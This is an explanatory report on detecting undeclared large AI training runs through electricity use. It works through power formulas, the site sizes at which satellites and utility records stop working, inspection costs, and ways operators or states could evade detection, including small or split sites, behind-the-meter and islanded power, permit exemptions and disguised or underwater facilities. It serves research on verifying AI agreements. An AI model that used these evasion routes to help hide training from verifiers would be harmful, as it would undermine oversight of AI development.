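# Evading electricity-based detection of large AI training runs

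## What can electricity reveal about an AI training run?

Electricity-based detection is a proposed way to find large, undeclared artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Developing a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Chips turn electricity into heat as they do that arithmetic, so they need a large power supply, which is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five would use power monitoring to locate hidden computing sites. It is less clear how well this would work against someone trying to evade detection, and that depends a good deal on what the electricity evidence is meant to establish.

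An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running the model on huge quantities of text and other data, comparing its predictions with the data, and adjusting the numbers slightly, over and over. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both happen in data centres, often on the same chips. But a large training run is a single job in which thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, while inference rises and falls with demand and can run on scattered machines.

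The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications, both in research and in laws and draft treaties. The verifier is the government, treaty body or outside analyst trying to find out whether an undeclared run exists. The operator is the company or state that runs the computing site.

### From arithmetic to megawatts

The link between computation and power is one line of algebra:

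average power = total FLOP ÷ (duration × useful FLOP per joule)

A watt is one joule of energy per second. Dividing a run's total FLOP by the useful FLOP a site gets from each joule gives the energy the run needs, and dividing that energy by the run's duration gives its average power. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they draw power while they wait, which lowers the useful FLOP per joule.

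For a worked example, take a run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days on Nvidia's H100, a chip that reached customers in 2022. This is the reference run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a large run, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. It draws about 1.3 kilowatts (kW) once servers and cooling count towards the total, which works out at roughly 3 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. The rest follows:

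- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs 1.16 × 10^20 useful operations per second.
- At 4 × 10^14 per chip, that takes about 290,000 H100s, or other chips with the same combined capacity ("H100-equivalents").
- At 1.3 kW each, they draw about 380 megawatts (MW).
- Over 2,400 hours, they use about 900 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

That is roughly the average power draw of 300,000 American homes. Some of the inputs to this estimate are uncertain. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which would lower the estimate for the reference run to 290 MW.

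The formula also explains why power demand has grown more slowly than computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applied the same relation in a 2025 forecast written with the electricity research institute EPRI. Computation for the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Each year, leading AI chips had also become 40% more energy-efficient and runs had grown 26% to 50% longer. Dividing the growth in computation by the other two gives a little more than a doubling of power each year, close to Epoch's direct estimate of 2.2-fold for past growth. The largest runs drew more than 100 MW at the time, and Epoch expected them to draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030.

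As chips become more efficient, the same training run uses less electricity and becomes harder for a verifier to detect. The leading chips of late 2026 are four years newer than the H100. If efficiency improved by 40% a year over that time, in line with Epoch's trend, they do about 3.8 times as much work per joule, and the reference run needs only about 100 MW and 235 GWh. Epoch found slower progress, 26% a year, across a broader set of chips; at that rate the run still needs about 150 MW. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements of 2026 hardware, and the trends cover only chips, not networking or cooling. Number formats with fewer digits could reduce the power further. But few operators own only the newest chips, and an operator who cannot buy them needs more electricity to train the same model.

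| Chips | Useful work per joule, against the H100 | Average power, reference run | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 380 MW | 900 GWh |
| Late 2026, at 26% a year | 2.5 times | 150 MW | 360 GWh |
| Late 2026, at 40% a year | 3.8 times | 100 MW | 235 GWh |

A verifier would often use the formula in reverse, multiplying a site's electricity use by the best plausible FLOP per joule to get an upper limit on the computation done there. This limit is loose because it depends on which chips the site holds. For a site that used 900 GWh, it is 10^27 FLOP with H100s at 40% utilisation and nearly four times that with the best chips of 2026. It is also only an upper limit, since the site may have used its electricity for something else entirely.

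### A large load, an AI site, a training run

A verifier might want to establish that a site has a large electrical load, that the load is AI computing, or that the computing is training. Each finding requires different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the next.

The most direct use of electricity data is to find the load. A customer drawing hundreds of megawatts needs a substation and heavy lines, or its own power plant. How small a customer can be and still need these is a separate question, but the reference run is a very large customer by any standard.

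Showing that the load is AI computing is harder. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use most of their power during working hours. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, buildings full of refrigeration, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes have similarly flat profiles. To tell them apart, a verifier would normally need other evidence, such as images of the cooling equipment or records of chip purchases.

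A monthly energy total reveals almost nothing about whether a site is training a large model. Epoch estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand was split about equally among training, experiments and inference, so even a site that certainly does AI computing may well not be training anything large. More frequent readings can help, because power in a synchronised run rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected that rhythm in simulated readings, but they stress that such a meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself.

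Most ways of hiding a run undermine only one of these findings. Generating power on site, or spreading the run over many small sites, makes the load harder to find. A cover story leaves the load visible but misstates its purpose. Mixing the run into a cloud company's fleet, or making training resemble inference, leaves the AI computing visible too and hides only the training. Running more slowly reduces the load but lengthens the run, and moving abroad changes who holds the records.

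An evasion strategy can therefore be strong in one setting and useless in another. At a declared site, whose existence and stated use the verifier already knows, a private power plant hides nothing important if the verifier has a meter on the computing hall. At an undeclared site with its own power plant, disguising the once-a-second rhythm is pointless because nobody has a meter there to record it.

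### Who can see the evidence

The records and signals sit with different parties, and a verifier rarely has all of them.

| Observer | What the observer can learn | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | Each customer's energy use, commonly in steps of 15 minutes to an hour; the size of connection a customer requests | Its own meters |
| Grid operator | Flows on the high-voltage network, large connection requests, sudden swings in load | Its own instruments and data from utilities |
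| Regulator | Permits, connection filings, fuel and emissions reports | Domestic law |
| Owner of satellite images | Buildings, cooling plant, substations, some heat | Nobody's consent |
| Inspectorate with agreed meters | Power at the site's input or at individual racks, several readings a second | Consent of the host state and the operator |

The last two rows differ in kind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates unilateral verification, which a state can carry out by satellite or intelligence work without the other side's help, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected side takes part. It argues that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of what another state is doing, including its investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. These methods are therefore suited to finding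 electrical loads. Agreed meters can provide information more closely tied to the computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that could detect tampering and report remotely, but notes that they could not confirm what was being computed.

The difficulty of evasion depends greatly on who is hiding from whom. A company hiding from its own government faces a verifier with legal power over almost everyone in the table. The government can search the permit files, send inspectors and order the utility to hand over billing data. The company's best hope is that nobody thinks to look, or that an official who does look accepts an innocent explanation.

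A state hiding a training run from other states is in a far stronger position than a company hiding one from its own government. It can classify its grid statistics, order its utilities to say nothing, and put the site on a military base. Foreign verifiers then have only their own satellites and intelligence services (called "national technical means" in arms control) and any meters the state has accepted. An intermediate case is a company that hides with its government's quiet approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reporting duties would help identify such cases. A host government should notice a violation on its own territory before an international body does, so its failure to report one could count as a sign of complicity.

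### Power beside other means of verification

Inspectors would not have to rely on electricity alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips; taps on the network between chips; analog sensors, including power meters; whistleblower programmes; interviews with staff; and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement, less robust than any of the six. Inspectors could fit power meters to existing sites, but the technique still has unsolved technical problems. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know and how loyal those people are. For the accounting as a whole, Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips directly and inspect the places that hold them, because electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be more intrusive.

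Chip tracking also has a gap. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which have a known owner. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The reference run needs 290,000 H100-equivalents, so current chip records could not rule out such a run, which is a fair reason to want evidence from electricity as well.

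### Which runs a rule would cover

An undeclared run matters to a verifier only if a rule required the developer to declare it or prohibited the run altogether. Such rules usually set a threshold in FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example. President Trump later revoked it, but other laws kept the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

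According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, the European Union's AI Act places basic duties on general-purpose models from 10^23 FLOP and its heaviest duties on those from 10^25. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model, which no power threshold would detect. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a $500 million annual revenue test for the developer. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, so a model can reach the threshold through stages of training done months apart at different sites. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

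Nothing comparable exists in US federal law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would cover models above 10^26 operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills before Congress on December 4, 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three were still proposals. The threshold is disputed. In October, the investor David Sacks wrote a post attacking another draft for setting it at 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

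The thresholds in proposed treaties vary much more widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10^23, and monitor anything above 10^22. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other drafts with numerical thresholds. One, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. The other two, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, would require licenses for runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27.

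The formula converts each of these into an electrical load. The figures below assume 100 days of training on H100s; on the best chips of late 2026, they could be almost four times lower.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100-equivalents | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher draft: monitoring | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^23 | EU: basic duties; Scher draft: ban on further training of existing models | 29 | 38 kW |
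| 10^24 | Scher draft: ban on training | 290 | 380 kW |
| 10^25 | EU: heaviest duties; Al Ramiah draft: ban; Miotti and Aguirre drafts: licence | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| 10^26 | California, New York; FRONTIER Act as introduced | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 | Miotti and Aguirre drafts: ban | 290,000 | 380 MW |

Two of the drafts also cap processing speed, which can be converted to power without assuming how long a run lasts. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10^20. If those figures refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 13 MW and 130 MW of H100s. The reference run would take about 290 days instead of 100 under Aguirre's cap, and about eight years under Miotti and colleagues' cap.

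The motive to hide a training run also varies across the table. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which gives a company little reason to conceal a 38 MW load. A ban gives it a stronger reason, and the strictest bans begin at the smallest loads. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would average about 1.1 MW over 100 days on H100s, similar to a hospital's load.

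## How large must a site be before its power draw gives it away?

A hospital-sized load is easy to measure, but it attracts no suspicion because there are so many hospitals. Far fewer sites draw several hundred megawatts, so those that do stand out more. Published estimates put the point below which a site no longer stands out near 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide it. The evidence for that figure is thin, and the evidence for any threshold for hidden sites is even thinner.

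### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the "breaking point" of each detection method, the site size below which it stops working. They considered sites from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100, at about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. Much of their analysis concerns cooling, because the equipment that removes the chips' heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

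Koopmanschap and Barten based their counts of similar sites on *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry. The ranges below are 70% confidence intervals, except at 1 MW. *Compute at Scale* gives no estimate for that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the count between those for larger and smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Load | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large, 2023 |
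|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or long rows of chillers | 110–225 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The load at the top of the table may be an underestimate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, including servers and network switches. Cooling on this scale is conspicuous. At a Virginia site with 88,000 H100-equivalents, analysts could tell that one building was running because its cooling-tower fans were blurred in the satellite image (Epoch AI, *CoreWeave Chester VA*).

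A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could be spotted by its cooling towers, because the chips fit in about 2,000 square metres and cooling towers are normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A utility would also notice the 10 MW load, but couldn't identify it as AI from its size alone. Koopmanschap and Barten point to other large users of electricity, including 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses.

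The mismatch disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The cooling units outside it look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings, and millions of businesses draw a similar amount of power.

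Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that without concealment, sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much worse below that. With concealment, they think a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that they did not investigate concealment enough and that its potential is very uncertain.

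Seawater would carry heat away from an underwater site, so the site would need no cooling towers or chillers, and Teague and colleagues think thermal imaging would probably miss it outside shallow, calm water. But the site would need pressure vessels and a power cable, and only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide. Large training clusters also need frequent repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues think an operator would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines.

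### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

The 10 MW figure rests mainly on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is very little evidence for a general rule. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program found, and even a perfect score on ten sites is compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%. They also do not report how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. They acknowledge that the figure depends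 on a single analysis, and add that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

Other researchers are more cautious about satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, though cooling could help. It also suggests using infrared images, since a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature.

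Some large sites also lack obvious outdoor cooling, the main visual clue, even though nobody tried to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a standard Amazon data centre that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Until then, a satellite search that relies on outdoor cooling could miss sites well above 10 MW.

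### What has an open search found?

Epoch AI runs the most extensive public search for large AI data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch had found 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by November 2025. By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it had found 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its database now covers 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW), an average of about 200 MW each.

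Epoch's search for data centres usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an existing database. If these give only a county or a city, its analysts look through satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

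Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists adds that truck loading bays around a large building suggest a warehouse. It recommends images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better for identifying these features, and better than 30 centimetres for the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering the land area of the United States once would cost roughly $140 million at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites doesn't need to buy images, but members of the public who do have good reason to start from a tip.

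Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and these permits list the number and size of the generators. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though this is less reliable at the largest AI sites.

To estimate a site's power from an image, analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A model built from the specifications of hundreds of products converts these observations into cooling capacity, and then into electrical load. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Epoch thinks 80% of its estimates of the computing hardware's electrical load are within a factor of 1.4 of the true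 value. Mistaking the type of equipment can produce far larger errors. Epoch once treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Epoch's results show that outsiders can find and measure very large sites at modest cost, but they are weak evidence about hidden sites, because most of the owners announced their projects or filed public permits. Epoch also says that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. The missing 54% need not be hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has concentrated on the United States.

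### How many sites look alike?

Pilz and Heim's counts are more than three years old and were always rough. For sites above 100 MW, they added up the data centres that large technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total power consumption. They used that figure to estimate the number of sites between 10 and 100 MW. They expected to have missed many sites, especially in China and among companies that run data centres for their own use.

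Newer counts use different definitions, which makes them hard to compare:

- Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counted 1,297 large data centres run by the biggest cloud and internet companies. That is already close to the top of the 2023 range for sites above 10 MW, and it leaves out every other kind of owner.
- ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024), in an updated forecast, expected 8,821 data centres of all sizes by the end of 2026.
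- The 451 Research database covers more than 13,000, according to Bordelon, writing for Princeton University's library in June 2026.

Growth has been fastest among the largest sites. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that the biggest companies' capacity grew 36% worldwide in a year. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, reports that the capacity of specialised AI data centres, which the agency tracks by satellite, more than tripled in 18 months. A verifier looking for a hidden 100 MW site therefore has more similar sites to tell it apart from than in 2023, and the number of those sites matters as much as the quality of the images.

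### What does one true find cost?

Suppose there is one hidden site. The verifier screens every site of about that size, using satellite images or electricity records, and sends inspectors to each one the screen flags. Most of the flagged sites will be innocent if the pool is large, even when the screen is accurate. The average number of inspections for each true find is:

inspections per find = 1 + (look-alike sites × false-alarm rate) ÷ (hidden sites × chance of flagging each one)

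The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that a screen flags. The table compares a good screen, which has a 1% false-alarm rate and always flags the hidden site, with a weak screen, which has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% chance of flagging the hidden site. Nobody has counted all the look-alike sites, so the pool sizes are assumptions. They are two to four times the top of the 2023 ranges, to allow for growth and for mines, factories and hospitals.

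| Size of hidden site | Look-alike sites (assumed) | Inspections per find, good screen | Inspections per find, weak screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 500 | 6 | 51 |
| 10 MW | 5,000 | 51 | 501 |
| 1 MW | 100,000 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

An international inspectorate could manage six visits, and probably 51. At 1 MW, inspection is hopeless with either screen, and the good screen is unrealistic anyway because sites that small lack the distinctive cooling equipment. At 10 MW, feasibility is uncertain and depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is one of the numbers missing from the account of Clymer's test.

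The table also assumes that a hidden site exists. If the chance that one exists is only one in ten, the expected number of inspections per find rises about tenfold, to 501 for a 10 MW site with the good screen. Inspectors would usually find nothing, and the inspected states might lose patience.

A verifier can improve these odds by combining methods. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so a site that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual load. Suppose the verifier has two weak screens of the kind in the table and inspects only sites that both flag. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the number of inspections needed to find a 1 MW site falls from 10,001 to 1,001. But the chance of catching the site also falls, from one in two to one in four. In practice the false alarms would overlap,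 because a building with a large, steady load usually has large cooling equipment as well, so a refrigerated warehouse, for example, could trigger both screens.

Easier checks can rule out many suspected sites before anyone visits them. A government looking for a site at home can look up the owner, read the permits and ask what the building is for. A foreign verifier has fewer such options and depends more on inspections. Baker and colleagues likewise see satellite and infrared images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A tip from an employee could be more useful than either, since it might reduce the pool from thousands of sites to one.

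### Why the same capability fits in a smaller site

The size at which a site's power draw gives it away is better expressed in megawatts than in chips, because cooling equipment depends on how much heat a site produces, and newer chips produce less heat for the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 MW only if the chips are H100s. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page already shows 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW, not counting cooling. If efficiency has risen 40% a year since the H100, 10,000 H100-equivalents on the best chips of late 2026 would need only about 3 MW, roughly the size of the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

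In 100 days, a site just below 10 MW could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with H100s, or about 10^26 with the best current chips, which is the threshold in California and New York. A 1 MW site with the same chips could reach 10^25 in that time, enough to trigger the EU's heaviest duties.

Individual sites are also getting more computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That is about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt in roughly two years. Part of the gain comes from adding newer chips to an older stock, so it overstates how fast the best chips are improving.

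Better algorithms have a separate effect. They reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability, whatever chips it runs on. The two gains multiply:

power needed after t years = power needed now ÷ (yearly chip gain × yearly algorithm gain)^t

If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms don't change, a model that needs a 100 MW site today would need a 10 MW site in just under seven years. If algorithms also halved the required operations every year, an assumption made for illustration, the same drop would take a little over two years. The most advanced models may still need enormous sites, because developers tend to spend efficiency gains on larger runs. But an agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its FLOP threshold as algorithms improved, so the sites that inspectors needed to find would shrink with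 improvements in both chips and algorithms. Splitting a run between sites would further reduce the size of each one.

Controls on new chips could slow this down. Koopmanschap and Barten note that production is concentrated in a few companies, so an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory. If that worked, a hidden site could use only chips that existed when the agreement began, not later, more efficient ones. Algorithms would still improve, so a site that was just large enough to find at the start might later be too small to find.

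## Does a data centre that makes its own power disappear from view?

An operator who can't reduce a data centre's electricity use can still keep it out of the utility's sales records by generating the power on site. This works well against anyone who relies on those records, but less well against a verifier who looks for the power plant, which needs fuel, land and usually a permit. How much it helps the operator depends first on whether the site stays connected to the public grid.

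### With and without a grid connection

The meter sits where a customer's wires join the grid. Power generated on the customer's side is "behind the meter", and the utility does not record it as a sale. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) notes that the industry uses this term interchangeably with "off-grid" and "islanded", which causes confusion because many of these sites have a grid connection.

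One example is a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generators and permission to import 250 MW. The utility's bills would show at most a quarter of the load, and might show almost nothing in a month when the generators ran reliably. But the owner would have had to request the connection, and the grid operator would have good reason to ask what happens if the generators fail, since at least 750 MW of the load would then have to be switched off or supplied some other way.

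A data centre can also draw power from a neighbouring plant that is connected to the grid. In May 2026, Texas approved such an arrangement between a 760 MW data centre and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. State law requires a review of certain deals with existing plants because those deals take power away from other customers.

An islanded site has no grid connection at all, so the utility has nothing to bill and no request to study.

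| Record | Own power, with a grid connection | Islanded site |
|---|---|---|
| Metered sales | Imports only | None |
| Connection request and grid study | Yes, though perhaps for less than the full load | None |
| Contract for backup power | Usually | None |
| Air permit for the generators | Usually | Usually |
| Gas contract and pipeline filings | Yes, if it burns piped gas | Yes, if it burns piped gas |
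| Land and building permits | Yes | Yes |

Utilities already have records of many sites that now run entirely on their own power, because the owners have applied for a grid connection and are using generators until it arrives. Elon Musk's company xAI did this at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis. According to Latitude Media, the research firm BloombergNEF expects most data centres to have grid connections. Sites whose owners have never applied for one are therefore less common than talk of "off-grid" data centres suggests.

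### How common is on-site generation?

By October 2026, American developers had announced more than 115 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres. In 2026, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, put the capacity under construction at 15.8 GW and the capacity in operation at 4.9 GW. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports all three figures, drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review.

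Cleanview's own publications support the overall picture. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, Thomas (2026) wrote on October 21 that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Cleanview's online tracker later listed 126.6 GW across 116 plants, including those already running.

The 15.8 GW figure for capacity under construction is the least reliable of the three. Cleanview's breakdown by manufacturer attributes only about 4.3 GW of it to the five largest suppliers. The other 11.5 GW would have to come from smaller suppliers or from generators whose maker is unknown. The figure for operating capacity is easier to believe. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of computing equipment to be running on its own power by the end of 2026, and a site needs more generating capacity than its computing equipment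 uses, to cover cooling and breakdowns.

Other counts of announced projects vary widely. BloombergNEF found 114 GW worldwide in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November it had found 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The non-profit Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW in the United States by mid-2026. But in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026), the analyst behind that count said it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals are real. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders, which come to 75 GW.

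Companies plan data centres that make their own power mainly so they can open them sooner. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the plans to delays in connecting to the grid, and Newsroom America reports that a connection can take as long as a decade. AI companies expect to earn so much from each extra month of computing that they'll pay more for power if they can get it earlier.

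### Do honest power plants provide cover for a hidden one?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hiding a data centre from power monitoring is "relatively straightforward at any scale", because an operator can generate power off the grid. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make off-grid generation normal. If so, an official who noticed a private gas plant could assume it was there for an innocent reason.

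That would probably satisfy a casual observer, but a verifier could go through the known plants one by one. Cleanview lists 116, far fewer than the thousands of look-alike sites in a search for 10 MW loads. It offers subscribers each plant's location, generating units, air permit and satellite images. A government could ask each owner what the computers are for.

A large plant's absence from such lists would be suspicious. Global Energy Monitor (2026) tries to catalogue every oil and gas plant in the world with units of at least 50 MW, or 20 MW in the European Union and the United Kingdom. It adds identical engines together, so an operator could not stay below the threshold just by using many small ones. A plant for the 380 MW reference run would be far above the threshold, but a 10 MW site could run on a handful of engines and stay well below it.

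Many developers use holding companies with uninformative names, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, and there is no public list of data-centre projects. But Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding hundreds of them. Thomas also shows a satellite image of gas engines at a data centre in West Jordan, Utah. The site had begun operating with almost no press coverage, although it is one of the largest self-powered data centres in the country. These developers were trying to avoid publicity rather than inspectors, though, and nobody knows how many sites Cleanview has missed.

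Other self-powered data centres would also provide cover mainly in the United States. Only 16 GW of BloombergNEF's 181 GW is elsewhere, so a self-powered data centre would still be rare in most countries.

On-site generation hides how much computation a known site is doing more than it hides the site itself. Without utility bills, a verifier would need fuel records or an agreed meter to estimate the most computation the site could have done.

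### Who regulates private power?

No single American agency oversees every data centre that makes its own power. Federal electricity regulators oversee interstate transmission and wholesale sales, so a plant that serves only its own site may fall outside their authority. State commissions oversee retail sales, so the rules may depend on whether the data centre owns its generators or buys power from a company that does. Fortune (2026) reports that neither the local utility nor the grid operator has to approve a behind-the-meter project.

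Tom's Hardware reports that some states have further loosened their rules on who may build power plants and where. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that exempts suppliers with no grid connection from regulation as public utilities. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act, which would exempt such suppliers from federal electricity regulation.

Islanding also creates a gap in federal statistics. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of generators covers plants of 1 MW or more, but only if they are connected to the grid. Even a very large islanded plant can therefore be missing from the most obvious national list.

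Environmental law still applies to a data centre that makes its own power. Holbrook and colleagues explain that American air permits depend on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full capacity all year. A typical gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant faces a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. One that could emit more than 100 tons needs an operating permit, which adds monitoring and reporting. These thresholds are lower in areas with poor air quality.

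Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative emission rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, at which a plant of about 259 MW emits 250 tons a year. Generators supplying 380 MW for the reference run could emit about 370 tons a year. On the best chips of late 2026, the same run might need only 100 MW and emit 97 tons, just under both federal thresholds. More efficient chips would therefore reduce regulatory scrutiny as well as power demand, though the operator would normally still need a state permit.

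Scrutiny varies greatly by state. In Texas, the applicant for a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant paid a $900 fee and received a permit in under four weeks. In New Mexico, the gas turbines planned for Oracle's Project Jupiter drew about 7,155 public comments, and the applicant withdrew the turbine proposal. Even the Texas permit left a public record, but an operator trying to avoid attention would much prefer the Texas process to New Mexico's.

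Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. The reference run takes 100 days, so it could start and finish within such an exemption. But according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites, and opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

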